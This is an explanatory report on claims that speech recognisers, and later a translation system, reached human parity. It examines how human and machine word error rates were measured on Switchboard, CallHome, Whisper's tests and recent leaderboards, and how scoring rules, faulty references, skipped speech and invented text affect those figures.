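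The strongest reason to doubt the comparison on CallHome is the missing context. Friends and relatives mention people and events without explaining them, and a listener who has followed the call from the start can often work out a mumbled name or an unfinished sentence. Someone who hears only three seconds has much less context. Stolcke and Droppo accepted that cutting up the calls removed a possible human advantage over the technology of the time. IBM soon had transcribers work more carefully and with access to whole conversations. Their best result was an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, both below the machine's error rates.

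### How the claim changed in 2017

By the time the report appeared in a journal, its title had changed from "Achieving Human Parity" to "Towards Human Parity", and its abstract referred to "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription" instead of "the human error rate" on the test. Xiong and colleagues now called their human baseline "one point on a continuum" of human effort, and expected that more transcribers, more training or a chance to settle disagreements would lower the error rate. They also pointed out that this rate measured disagreement between two human transcripts. They had treated NIST's transcript as correct because it was older and had taken more work to produce.

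The team also narrowed its main conclusion to conversations between strangers, where it judged that a machine could perform comparably to people if it had enough training speech of the same kind. CallHome did not meet that condition. To train its first-stage language model, the team had about 200,000 words of CallHome transcripts, compared with 3 million from Switchboard and 21 million from Fisher, a later collection of telephone calls. The revised abstract still reports that the system beat the transcribers on both sets, but in a footnote to the conclusion the team concedes that people could probably do much better on CallHome with more effort and context. Microsoft's project page lists conversations between people who know each other, meetings and distant microphones among the harder problems the project would extend to.

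## How many errors do human transcribers make?

The 4% word error rate (WER) that researchers long quoted for human transcription of telephone calls was the average for the court reporters and temporary employees who typed the Switchboard transcripts. According to Lippmann, linguists and speech scientists measured it by checking more than 14,000 of the words. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, examined the sound wave, and voted on utterances that were faint, hurried or partly drowned out by the other speaker. The machine in Lippmann's comparison had a WER of 43%, so his conclusion would have been the same if the human figure had been 2% or 8%. By 2016, a difference of one percentage point was enough to determine whether people or machines were more accurate.

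Lippmann's survey also contains evidence that the procedure can change a human error rate severalfold. When 15 people transcribed sentences read aloud from business news, their average WER was 1.9%, but a majority vote among three listeners reduced it to 0.5%. On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, native English speakers had a WER of 2.6% and Dutch listeners 7.4%. Experimenters also often corrected misspelt names, changing "Fanny May" to "Fannie Mae", which sometimes halved the error rate. Even so, a single range became customary. *Babel Overview* (2011), a presentation from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has a chart with one band, from 2% to 4%, for human transcription error on everything from read sentences to telephone calls.

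### Careful and quick transcripts

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which prepared reference transcripts for NIST's tests, measured how much its own transcribers disagreed. It transcribed 36 calls from NIST's 2003 test twice, using its most careful method, and the two sets of transcripts differed by 4.1% or 4.5%, depending on which served as the reference (Cieri, 2006, *What is Quality?*). This method usually has one annotator mark where each utterance begins and ends, another write down every word, a third check the transcript, and a lead annotator review it.

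Careful transcription took 35 to 50 hours of work for each hour of recording. That was too much for the 2,000 hours of training speech that DARPA's researchers needed, so the LDC also made quick transcripts, which differed from the careful ones by 6.2% to 6.5%. Stolcke and Droppo cite an LDC figure of 9.6% for quick transcription, which is probably higher because it compares quick transcripts with one another and so includes the errors in both. Microsoft used different but similar calls, and its 5.9% error rate for transcribers on Switchboard falls between the LDC's careful and quick rates.

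The range is wider still for news. Careful LDC transcripts of broadcast news differed by 0.9% to 1.3%, depending on which spellings the scoring program treated as equivalent. NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives a WER of 10.3% for the closed captions in a collection of broadcasts. People wrote both, but captions are written for viewers, who usually don't need every word.

Careful transcribers disagree mostly over judgment calls, not because they mishear. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, by Zayats, Tran and colleagues, reports that the LDC classed 95% of the differences this way. They involved contractions, rapid or difficult speech, and places where the speaker stumbled. If a caller says "I w- I went", one transcriber may write the broken-off word and another may leave it out. Ignoring such fragments and filled pauses ("uh", "um") reduced the LDC's best rate of 4.1% by 1.5 percentage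 points. Scoring against five independent transcripts instead of one reduced it by 2.3 points.

These disagreements were already a practical problem because DARPA wanted machines to reach a WER of 5.6% by 2007, only about one percentage point above the rate at which careful transcribers disagreed. Cieri suggested marking the unclear passages and leaving them out of the scoring, because resolving them was expensive and brought little benefit.

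### IBM's transcribers

Saon and colleagues at IBM thought that Microsoft's 5.9% for professional transcribers looked high beside Lippmann's 4%, so they ran their own measurement on the same recordings. They worked with Appen, IBM's usual transcription supplier, which chose four native speakers of American English for the quality of their past work. All four studied the LDC's rules for things such as contractions and partial words. Three of them transcribed every call independently, and the fourth, who was more senior, checked their work. Transcribing took 12 to 14 times the length of the recording, and checking took about twice its length.

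| | WER on Switchboard | WER on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1, before and after the check | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2, before and after the check | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3, before and after the check | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used the error rate of the best transcriber's checked work as its human baseline, which was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. It therefore concluded that machines could reach parity on Switchboard but hadn't yet, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

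On Switchboard, whether IBM's system made fewer errors than a human depends on the transcriber. It made fewer than two of the three transcribers before their transcripts were checked, and fewer than one of them afterward. The checked transcripts had an average WER of 5.3%, compared with 5.5% for the system. On CallHome, all three transcribers made fewer errors than the system, since even the least accurate had a WER of 8.7% before checking, compared with the system's 10.3%.

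The machine's error rate was 87% higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the best transcriber's was only a third higher. Saon and colleagues attributed the machine's larger increase partly to Switchboard having some of the same speakers in its test and training data, and partly to a shortage of CallHome training speech, which made up only 15 of nearly 2,000 hours. The shortage is the more convincing explanation, because Stolcke and Droppo found no major effect from the shared speakers.

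Stolcke and Droppo accepted that IBM had explored the limits of human accuracy much more thoroughly than Microsoft, but pointed out how much effort this took. The supplier knew about the experiment, the three transcribers and the checker listened to the calls 12 to 18 times between them, and IBM used the test scores to choose the best transcriber. Because more effort was always possible, Stolcke and Droppo asked where one should "draw the line on human effort".

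### Why the two CallHome figures differ so much

Microsoft and IBM measured fairly close human error rates on Switchboard, 5.9% and 5.1%, but their rates on CallHome, 11.3% and 6.8%, differed by 4.5 points. Much of that gap comes from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. On CallHome, they omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted these words 20 and 18 times. The ten most frequently omitted words account for 444 errors in Microsoft's transcripts and 135 in IBM's, and this difference alone explains about 1.4 of the 4.5 points.

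IBM's team told Stolcke and Droppo that its transcribers could listen to whole conversations, whereas Microsoft's had heard separate utterances. Hearing the whole call would help with unfamiliar words and ways of speaking. For ordinary words, a little context may be enough. Lippmann describes a 1963 experiment in which listeners heard fragments of students' conversations. They misheard about 45% of the words in fragments of 0.3 seconds, 15% at one second and 5% at two seconds. Hearing a whole conversation did not always help with names. IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times where the reference has "Bentsy", and Microsoft's transcribers wrote "Bensi" seven times. Nobody tested the same transcribers with and without the full calls, so the effect of context can't be separated from the effects of selection, instructions and extra time.

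Microsoft replied in August 2017 with a system whose WER on Switchboard was also 5.1%. It attributed IBM's lower human rate to a more elaborate process with several transcribers. The new result was stronger than the 2016 one because the system matched the best of three selected transcribers instead of a supplier's routine work. But 5.1% was the human rate for Switchboard's calls between strangers. On CallHome, the human rate was 6.8%, and the machine record, set by IBM only a few months earlier, had been 10.3%.

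### Which words people and machines get wrong

Stolcke and Droppo compared the kinds of errors that people and the machine made in Microsoft's 2016 transcripts, and found more similarities than differences. Speakers who were difficult for the machine also tended to be difficult for people. The correlation between human and machine error rates across speakers was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Both the machine and the transcribers made many of their errors on short, common words such as "I", "it", "and" and "a".

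The clear exception was the confusion of "uh" with "uh-huh". On CallHome, the machine mistook a hesitation for an acknowledgement 45 times, and the transcribers did so five times. The two sound similar, but someone who says "uh" wants to start or go on speaking, while someone who says "uh-huh" is listening and inviting the other person to continue. People probably tell them apart by the rhythm of speech and the state of the conversation, and Microsoft's system had no model of the conversation. The machine could not make the reverse error because its developers deleted every "uh" from its output before scoring. NIST's rules did not penalise a missing hesitation, so including one could only add errors.

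Stolcke and Droppo set up a guessing game at a speech technology conference in New Orleans in 2017 to see whether people could recognise a machine's mistakes. Players saw the reference for one utterance beside a human and a machine transcript, with the differences highlighted, and had to pick the human one. Most players had some background in speech processing, and the organisers told them about the confusion of "uh" and "uh-huh". They chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

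With that many trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 58%, so there may be a small difference. The players also couldn't hear the recordings, because the audio didn't work, and they saw only one utterance at a time, which would make it hard to identify someone who leaves out too many small words throughout a call.

In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) counted errors over all the calls, using the same human and machine transcripts, which Microsoft had given them. They found that people were more likely to miss a word and the machine was more likely to transcribe one incorrectly. The machine omitted 31% fewer words than the transcribers on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome.

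The difference was largest for what Mansfield and colleagues call conversational words, such as "uh-huh", "um" and "well". People missed 8% of these on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome. On CallHome, however, the machine mistook content words, which carry most of the meaning, for other words 80% more often than the transcribers did. It also inserted about three times as many content words, although people left more of them out. In one case it wrote "jazz exercise" for "jazzercise". When people inserted words, they tended to add an "a" or "the" that made a sentence more grammatical.

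Mansfield and colleagues concluded that a machine may need more accurate transcripts than humans produce to converse as well as a person. Listeners seem to use words like "um" and "uh-huh" to follow a conversation without noticing them, so they leave them out when transcribing. A machine that works from a transcript can use only the words written there. The team inferred this from earlier listening experiments and did not test it with a conversational system.

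### The same transcripts with a different score

Mansfield and colleagues also tried to reproduce Microsoft's error rates but could not, because its researchers had not described in detail how they cleaned up the transcripts before scoring. One likely difference is the treatment of contractions. Microsoft's scoring split "they're" into "they are", while Mansfield and colleagues kept it as one word.

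Suppose a caller says "I'm sure they're late" and a transcriber leaves out "they're". If contractions stay whole, this is one error in four words, a WER of 25%. If the scoring program splits them, two of six words are missing and the WER is 33%. If the transcriber instead writes "you're" for "they're", the WER is 25% with contractions whole and 17% with them split. Splitting contractions can therefore raise or lower the WER, depending on the errors.

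| | Microsoft's scoring | Mansfield and colleagues' scoring |
|---|---|---|
| People, Switchboard | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Machine, Switchboard | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| People, CallHome | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Machine, CallHome | 11.0% | 12.9% |

The human error rate on CallHome rose by 2.7 points, although neither the human nor the machine transcripts had changed. Keeping contractions whole also shortens the reference, from about 21,400 words to 20,200 on Switchboard. That alone would raise an error rate of 5.9% only to about 6.2%, so most of the increase must come from how the two teams matched words. The machine's lead on CallHome grew from 0.3 points to 1.1. Two of the statistical tests again showed no significant difference between people and machine, but a third, which compares error counts utterance by utterance, now showed a significant advantage for the machine.

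### Errors in the reference

A mistake in the reference transcript counts as an error against anyone who gets the word right. If 2% of the words in the reference are wrong, a perfect transcript has a WER of 2%, and one that happens to repeat the mistakes scores better. This also helps to explain the LDC's figures, because two transcripts that each depart from the speech in 2% of the words, in different places, will differ from each other by about 4%.

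ISIP, a group at Mississippi State, spent years correcting the original Switchboard transcripts and estimated the WER of the released version at 8% (ISIP, 1998). Its own correctors averaged 2.6% on fairly clear speech, and the best of them less than 0.5%, though the group warned that the average varied "dramatically" with the scoring convention. Later that year, ISIP reported that a new corrector, working with revised rules and quicker feedback, had an error rate below 1% on a conversation where the earlier rate was close to 3%. These rates are much lower than the LDC's, but people who share detailed rules will agree more often without necessarily hearing more accurately.

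Zayats and colleagues later compared the corrected transcripts with an earlier version of the same 1,126 conversations and found differences amounting to 5% of the words. They ignored some differences that only reflected transcription rules, which may be one reason their figure is below ISIP's 8%. Apart from misheard words, the earlier transcribers were four times as likely to miss a word as to add one. Some of the added words corrected the speaker's grammar. In one call, the speaker said "put in nursing home" and the transcriber supplied the missing "a". A recogniser scored against that transcript would be marked wrong for writing exactly what the speaker said.

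Those conversations belong to the collection that laboratories used for training. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a professional linguist to check the reference transcript for the Switchboard half of the 2000 test, on which the parity claims depended, against the recordings. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription orders but saw no machine output. Most of the changes were to contractions, because the program that prepared the original reference had expanded every one, turning "I'm" into "I am". Faria and colleagues then changed the scoring rules one at a time. The next table shows the effect on a later research system from IBM and on Microsoft's commercial service.

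| Change, added to those above it | IBM research system | Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reference and rules) | 4.63% | 8.62% |
| NIST's newer lists of equivalent words | 4.39% | 7.95% |
| Corrected reference | 2.72% | 6.08% |
| Contractions count as one word or two, as appropriate | 2.63% | 5.79% |
| Systems' hesitations removed | 2.45% | 5.30% |
| "Uh-huh" and similar words optional, and removed from systems' output | 2.37% | 4.54% |
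| Each side of a call scored as one long passage | 2.30% | 4.50% |

The two systems' measured error rates fell by about half, although neither system had improved. Correcting the reference had the largest effect. Some of the later steps are more debatable, because dropping "uh-huh" from the test removes words that are difficult for machines to recognize. These steps had little effect on the error rate of IBM's system, however.

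Faria and colleagues also examined how low a measured error rate could go by calculating an oracle error rate, the WER a system would have if it always picked the best of the alternatives it had considered. An ordinary recogniser with a WER of about 6% had an oracle rate of 0.18% once they added 28 missing words to its vocabulary and let it keep up to 10,000 alternatives for a phrase. Its alternatives therefore included almost everything in the corrected reference. The oracle rate does not predict real accuracy, because the best alternatives are chosen by comparing them with the reference, and a wrong word in the reference would be counted as correct.

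Error rates again varied widely by service across the four human transcription orders. TranscribeMe's "verbatim" transcripts, at $2.75 a minute, had a WER of 4.33%, and its "first draft" transcripts, at $0.79 a minute, had 12.95%. Rev.com's had 4.84% and cielo24's had 11.72%. In all four, about 97% of the words the transcribers wrote were correct, so the two high rates came mainly from omissions. Those two sets also lacked speaker labels, so Faria and colleagues had to score them against a merged version of the two sides of the conversation, which may have added some errors where people spoke at once.

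IBM's system, at 2.30%, made about half as many errors as the best of these services, but it had advantages that no transcriber had. Its developers had tuned it on the test calls, most of the speakers were in its training data, and it received the calls already divided into utterances. Its 2.30% also cannot be compared with the 5.1% of IBM's best transcriber in 2017, because the transcriber's rate was measured against the uncorrected reference. The corrections would probably have lowered that rate too, perhaps by as much as they lowered the system's.

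## How has speech recognition advanced since 2017?

In 2017, IBM's best human transcriber made about a third fewer errors than any machine on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Four years later, an IBM system matched that transcriber's word error rate of 6.8% on CallHome and had a lower rate than the transcriber on Switchboard, another set of calls (4.3% against 5.1%). By then, the two sets were of little use for measuring progress, and researchers were turning to more varied recordings.

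### The last Switchboard records

Even after deep networks replaced Gaussian mixtures, recognisers kept separate parts for sounds, pronunciation and language. From about 2019, the leading systems on Switchboard used an encoder-decoder network instead. The encoder turns an utterance into a series of lists of numbers, each summarising the sound around one moment. The decoder writes the transcript one word fragment at a time, using the text so far and the encoder's output. For each fragment, a calculation called attention gives every part of that output a weight, so the decoder draws mainly on the most relevant sounds. The network learns from recordings and their transcripts, without a pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov models.

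This design suits finished recordings better than live speech, because attention normally covers the whole utterance. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, adapted it to live speech. Their program transcribed all the speech so far again every 0.3 seconds, and released only the opening words on which all its leading candidate transcripts agreed. Three networks working together had a WER of 5.0% on Switchboard with an average delay of about 1.8 seconds. Cutting the delay to one second raised the WER to 5.5%.

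The "super-human" claim in the title depends on a human word error rate of 5.5%, the average of Microsoft's 5.9% and IBM's 5.1%. The system's error rate is only 0.1 percentage points below IBM's figure, a difference of about 20 words in the Switchboard half of the test. On CallHome, the same networks had an error rate of 10.1% even when run offline, so they made about 50% more errors than IBM's best transcriber.

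Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, combined four encoder-decoder networks with two separate language models to reach word error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. They attributed the system's lead over people on Switchboard to three things: most of the test speakers also appear in the training data, they had tuned some of the system's settings on the test calls, and the human error rate might be an overestimate.

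Their results on other telephone calls, where people were still slightly ahead, are consistent with the first two explanations. On calls from NIST's 2002 and 2004 evaluations, which the team had not used for tuning, the system's WER was 6.3% and 5.2%, compared with the human rates they cite of 6.0% and 4.7%. On the 2003 calls, the system's WER was 5.9% on one part and 7.2% on the other, compared with a human rate of 4.5%.

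Further gains on Switchboard would have meant little, because faults in the reference transcript accounted for more than a third of the IBM system's apparent errors, and a new system could have scored better just by reproducing those faults. In tests by Faria and colleagues on these calls, Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial services made about as many errors as the two most accurate human transcription orders, and cost 3 to 5 cents a minute instead of $1.25 or more.

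Accuracy on telephone calls between strangers was a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Microsoft itself had called parity "a moving target" that would shift as the task widened. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, collected error rates of 14% to 18% for five commercial services on podcasts in 2020, and 10% to 14% for cloud services on YouTube clips in June 2022. The rates were far higher for people who had speech disorders or were speaking a second language. Beaver called the parity claims of 2016 an "uncashed check" for many users, and recommended judging systems on collections of varied tasks instead of one test.

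The podcast and YouTube figures do not include human error rates for the same recordings, so they do not show how much better a person would have done. Some of the errors may also be differences in transcription style, as was the case with the podcasts that McNamara and colleagues tested.

### Whisper and its imperfect transcripts

OpenAI trained Whisper, which it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had some kind of transcript (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). "Weak supervision" means that nobody had checked most of these transcripts. The networks behind the Switchboard records learned from about 2,000 hours of telephone speech that people had transcribed for the purpose. About 438,000 hours of Whisper's training data were English speech with English text. The rest were speech in 96 other languages,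 or foreign speech paired with an English translation.

Many of the transcripts came from older speech recognisers, and a network trained on them would learn their errors. The team therefore wrote filters to detect machine output, such as transcripts entirely in capitals or without commas, which a person is unlikely to have written. After training a first version of the network, the team checked the sources on which it made the most errors and removed those whose transcripts were incomplete or misaligned with the audio.

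Whisper is a single encoder-decoder network. Radford and colleagues chose a standard design so that any improvement would come from the data. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, cut into short frames like those of the older recognisers, with 80 numbers describing each frame. The decoder first writes a marker for the language, then continues from further markers that specify whether to transcribe or translate and whether to add timestamps. For a long recording, the program uses the predicted timestamps to decide where the next 30 seconds should begin, and can give the decoder the preceding text as context.

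Adding training data reduced errors a lot at first and then much less. The team trained a medium-sized version on different amounts of audio and averaged its WER over 12 English test sets. The average was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486 hours. Using all 681,070 hours, more than 12 times as much, reduced it only to 9.9%. Radford and colleagues suggested that English recognition might be approaching human accuracy, leaving little room for improvement. They also suggested that the network might have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from so much speech.

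### Robustness across tests

Whisper's developers tested it without first training or tuning it on any benchmark's training data. Its results were therefore a different kind of claim from a Switchboard record. LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, illustrates the difference. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 had a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clearer recordings, slightly below the 5.8% that its developers measured for people. Later systems reduced the rate to 1.4%. But systems trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a person there made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings.

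Radford and colleagues attributed this to a difference in preparation. A system trained on hundreds of hours of audiobooks has practiced on the same kind of speech, microphones and transcription style as the test, while a human transcriber usually has not. The test therefore measures the machine's performance on familiar material but the person's on unfamiliar material. A fairer comparison would use a machine that had not trained on similar material.

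To isolate the effect, "Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier network trained on LibriSpeech. The two had the same error rate on LibriSpeech's clearer recordings.

| Test | WER of the LibriSpeech system | WER of Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clearer recordings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
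| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Meetings, headset microphones (AMI) | 37.0% | 16.9% |

Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 model had the same error rate on LibriSpeech's test-clean set, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across 13 other tests. It also roughly matched the accuracy of the one person tested, both on LibriSpeech and on other datasets.

Whisper's WER on Switchboard was still more than three times the record of 4.3%. Part of that gap reflects transcription style, since Whisper had not been trained on Switchboard's transcripts. Whisper's team tried to remove such differences before scoring, and its clean-up program lowered Whisper's error rates on the two sets of telephone calls more than those of other systems. IBM's system was still clearly the better choice for Switchboard calls, but Whisper was safer for a recording of unknown origin.

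Radford and colleagues then compared Whisper with professional transcribers. They sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings to five transcription services. Four services used only human transcribers, and their error rates were only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth used computer-assisted transcription and did best, with a WER 1.15 points below Whisper's. Like Microsoft in 2016, the team measured the ordinary output of commercial services, and 25 recordings are too few to establish a difference of a fraction of a point. But the material was much more varied than Switchboard, and Whisper had not been trained on it. The team described the result as "very close to human-level accuracy" and did not claim parity.

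### Systems in late 2026

Developers now compare systems mainly on collections of tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, runs one of the best known. It scores every system with the same program, which removes punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardises numbers and spellings (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). By March 2026 it covered 86 systems and 12 sets of recordings. The next table gives the lowest average WER in each part at that time, with a later version of Whisper for comparison.

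| Recordings | Lowest average WER | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| English clips of up to about 30 seconds (eight sets, including meetings, audiobooks and talks) | 5.42% (Cohere Labs Transcribe) | 7.44% |
| Longer English recordings (earnings calls, interviews and TED talks) | 7.32% (ElevenLabs Scribe v2) | 11.2% |
| German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, read aloud | 2.67% (ElevenLabs Scribe v2) | 4.81% |

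The third row has the lowest rates because people read the text aloud, not because these languages are easier than English.

Srivastav and colleagues compare the systems only with one another, so their figures cannot establish parity. A rough calculation suggests the best systems have overtaken ordinary transcription services on varied English recordings. The 25 recordings in OpenAI's human comparison came from a set of 46 on which Whisper's WER was 8.4%. The leading system makes 35% fewer errors than Whisper large-v3 on the leaderboard's longer recordings. The same reduction would lower the 8.4% WER by about three points, well over the 1.15 points that separated Whisper from the best service. This estimate assumes the improvement carries over from one set of recordings to another and that faulty references account for few of Whisper's errors.

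Many of the leading systems are speech-capable language models, which join a speech encoder to a large language model already trained on vast amounts of text. The language model takes the encoder's output in place of text and writes the transcript. At least six of the ten systems with the lowest WER on short English clips had this design, although the top one used a decoder that had not been trained on text beforehand. The extra accuracy comes with slower processing. Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, an NVIDIA system with a simpler decoder and an average WER of 6.05%, processed an hour of audio in about a second on one graphics processor, while the language-model systems in the top ten took between 9 and 25 seconds. Even the slowest of these is hundreds of times faster than a human transcriber.

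Developers can train on public test recordings, deliberately or by accident, and Srivastav and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Hugging Face has since added 11 sets of recordings that it keeps private to the Open ASR Leaderboard. In November 2026 it also added Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

New systems arrive every few weeks. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, first in its index for transcription of finished recordings. The system's WER was 1.7%, compared with 4.7% for StepFun's previous version, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). The index and the Hugging Face leaderboard use different recordings, so the 1.7% is not comparable with Cohere's 5.42%.

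Other developers have focused on live speech. Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe on September 1, 2026. Stasimioti (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Muse Voice Transcribe for Multilingual Transcription* that the system transcribes people as they talk, labels each speaker and detects when someone has finished a turn, and that Meta trained it on more than 70 languages.

### Skipped speech

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested Muse Voice Transcribe and ten other systems on live dictation, where the transcript goes straight into an email or message. They point out that a word error rate of 9% on an eleven-sentence message could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing. A reader may be able to guess what a wrong word should have been, but cannot know that a sentence is missing.

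One member of the team read 106 English messages aloud, 73 of them in a quiet room and 16 in a whisper. Qwen3-ASR, Zoom Scribe and two AssemblyAI systems left out 26% to 32% of the whispered words. The other seven systems left out at most 3%. Since 16 messages from one speaker are weak evidence, the team repeated the test with recordings of 107 people who each whispered the same well-known passage. The last column of the table gives the share of words that each system left out in these recordings.

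| System | WER, quiet room | WER, whispered | Words omitted, 107 whispering speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 6.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe (OpenAI) | 7.3% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Zoom Scribe | 7.4% | 34.7% | 23.3% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 8.2% | 30.5% | 7.3% |
| Whisper large-v3, run by the team | 8.3% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| Muse Voice Transcribe (Meta) | 9.5% | 11.3% | 0.3% |
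| Qwen3-ASR, run by the team | 13.6% | 46.6% | 30.6% |

Zoom's and OpenAI's systems had almost the same ordinary error rates in the quiet room, so those rates did not reveal the difference between them. The same four systems lost words in the larger test, and this time Whisper did too, so the division into two groups is less clear than it first appeared. The quiet-room rates also count harmless differences as errors. For example, Meta's system spelled out 47% of the numbers that should have been in digits.

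The omissions had more than one cause. Dictation software often contains a detector that identifies which parts of the audio are speech. Qwen's omissions came from the detector in the team's own installation, and a more lenient setting reduced the omitted words from 32% to 6%. Changing how Zoom's and AssemblyAI's services detected that a speaker had finished helped much less, leaving at least 21% of the words missing. AssemblyAI's two systems each cut off the end of 4 of the 16 whispered messages, which leaves text that may look complete. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they have published their recordings, transcripts and code, so others can check the results.

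Speech recognition systems can also leave out speech when someone changes language. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram's Nova-3 and the team's Whisper left out the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings that joined English to a second language.

### Invented text

A recogniser can also write words that nobody spoke. Radford and colleagues reported that Whisper sometimes repeated a phrase in a loop, or produced a transcript "entirely unrelated to the actual audio". Early versions guessed speakers' names, because many transcripts on the internet include them. These errors occur because the decoder has learned which text usually accompanies recordings on the internet, and can produce plausible text even when the audio gives it little information.

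Mansoor and colleagues gave ten clips of silence or background noise to the version of Whisper that OpenAI hosts for prerecorded audio. It produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." The team's own installation of Whisper replaced all the speech in two short Spanish clips with a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias." Word error rate (WER) cannot be calculated for a clip without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. In a long recording with some silent stretches, the invented words would count as only a few insertions, however misleading they were.

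Methods that reduce invented text can cause more speech to be skipped. When the team used a detector called Silero to remove silence before the audio reached Whisper, the invented text on the ten clips disappeared, but Whisper's WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another detector, TEN, the WER on whispered messages was 10.7%, but invented text remained on two of the ten clips. An application's accuracy can therefore depend as much on the detector as on the recogniser listed on a leaderboard.

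Some tests now count the errors that matter most for a particular use. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 details that a computer would need transcribed exactly, such as email addresses, phone numbers and file names. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a word error rate near 10% on the recordings, but Whisper got 188 of the details wrong and Parakeet got 314 wrong.

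## What did Microsoft claim about Chinese news translation in 2018?

In March 2018, 17 months after its claim about telephone speech, Microsoft announced that a research system could translate sentences from Chinese news into English as well as a person. Xuedong Huang, who had also led the speech work, said his team had dreamed of this but had not expected to achieve it so soon. Machine translation had improved quickly over the previous two years, and Google had already reported that its system was approaching human quality.

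### From phrases to the Transformer

For ten years, Google Translate had split each sentence into words and short phrases and translated them largely independently. In September 2016, Google switched its Chinese to English service, which handled about 18 million translations a day, to an encoder-decoder network that processes the whole sentence. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that bilingual raters scored 500 translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60% of the gap between the old system and the human translators. Google described this as a 60% reduction in errors, although the raters did not count errors. The sentences were short and fairly simple, and Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at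 Production Scale*, wrote that machine translation was "by no means solved".

Google's network was recurrent, so it read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, which instead uses attention within the sentence to compute the numbers that represent each word from every other word at once. This makes training much faster. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, a Transformer reached a BLEU score of 28.4 for English to German, more than two points above any earlier system. Microsoft built its Chinese system on this design.

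### What Microsoft added

A plain Transformer trained on 18 million Chinese-English sentence pairs did worse on the test than the best system at WMT 2017, from the Chinese search company Sogou. Three Microsoft teams in Beijing and Redmond then added several methods.

One of them, back-translation, was already common. Most text has no translation, so developers have an English-to-Chinese system translate genuine English sentences and add the resulting pairs to the training data for a Chinese-to-English system. The Chinese may be clumsy, but the system learns to write English from the genuine sentences. Microsoft's joint training does this in both directions. Each system makes training pairs for the other, both retrain, and the improved systems make better pairs. Improbable translations count for less in training, which limits the damage from bad ones.

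Dual learning also uses both directions. The Chinese to English system translates a Chinese sentence that has no human translation, and the reverse system calculates how probable the original Chinese is, given that English. If the translation has lost a "not", the original becomes less probable and the first system receives a smaller reward. A second form of dual learning works on existing pairs. For a Chinese sentence x and its translation y, the rules of probability require that

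P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

because both sides equal the probability of the pair. Two systems trained separately will usually violate this rule, so Microsoft trained them together and penalised the difference.

Two other methods address a weakness of decoders, which generate text from left to right and cannot go back, so an early mistake can cause later ones. In a deliberation network, one decoder generates a complete draft and a second generates the final translation from both the Chinese and the draft, so it can use words that come later in the sentence. Agreement regularisation trains a second system that generates the translation from the last word to the first. This system usually assigns a low probability to a translation that goes wrong towards its end, and training penalises disagreement between the two systems.

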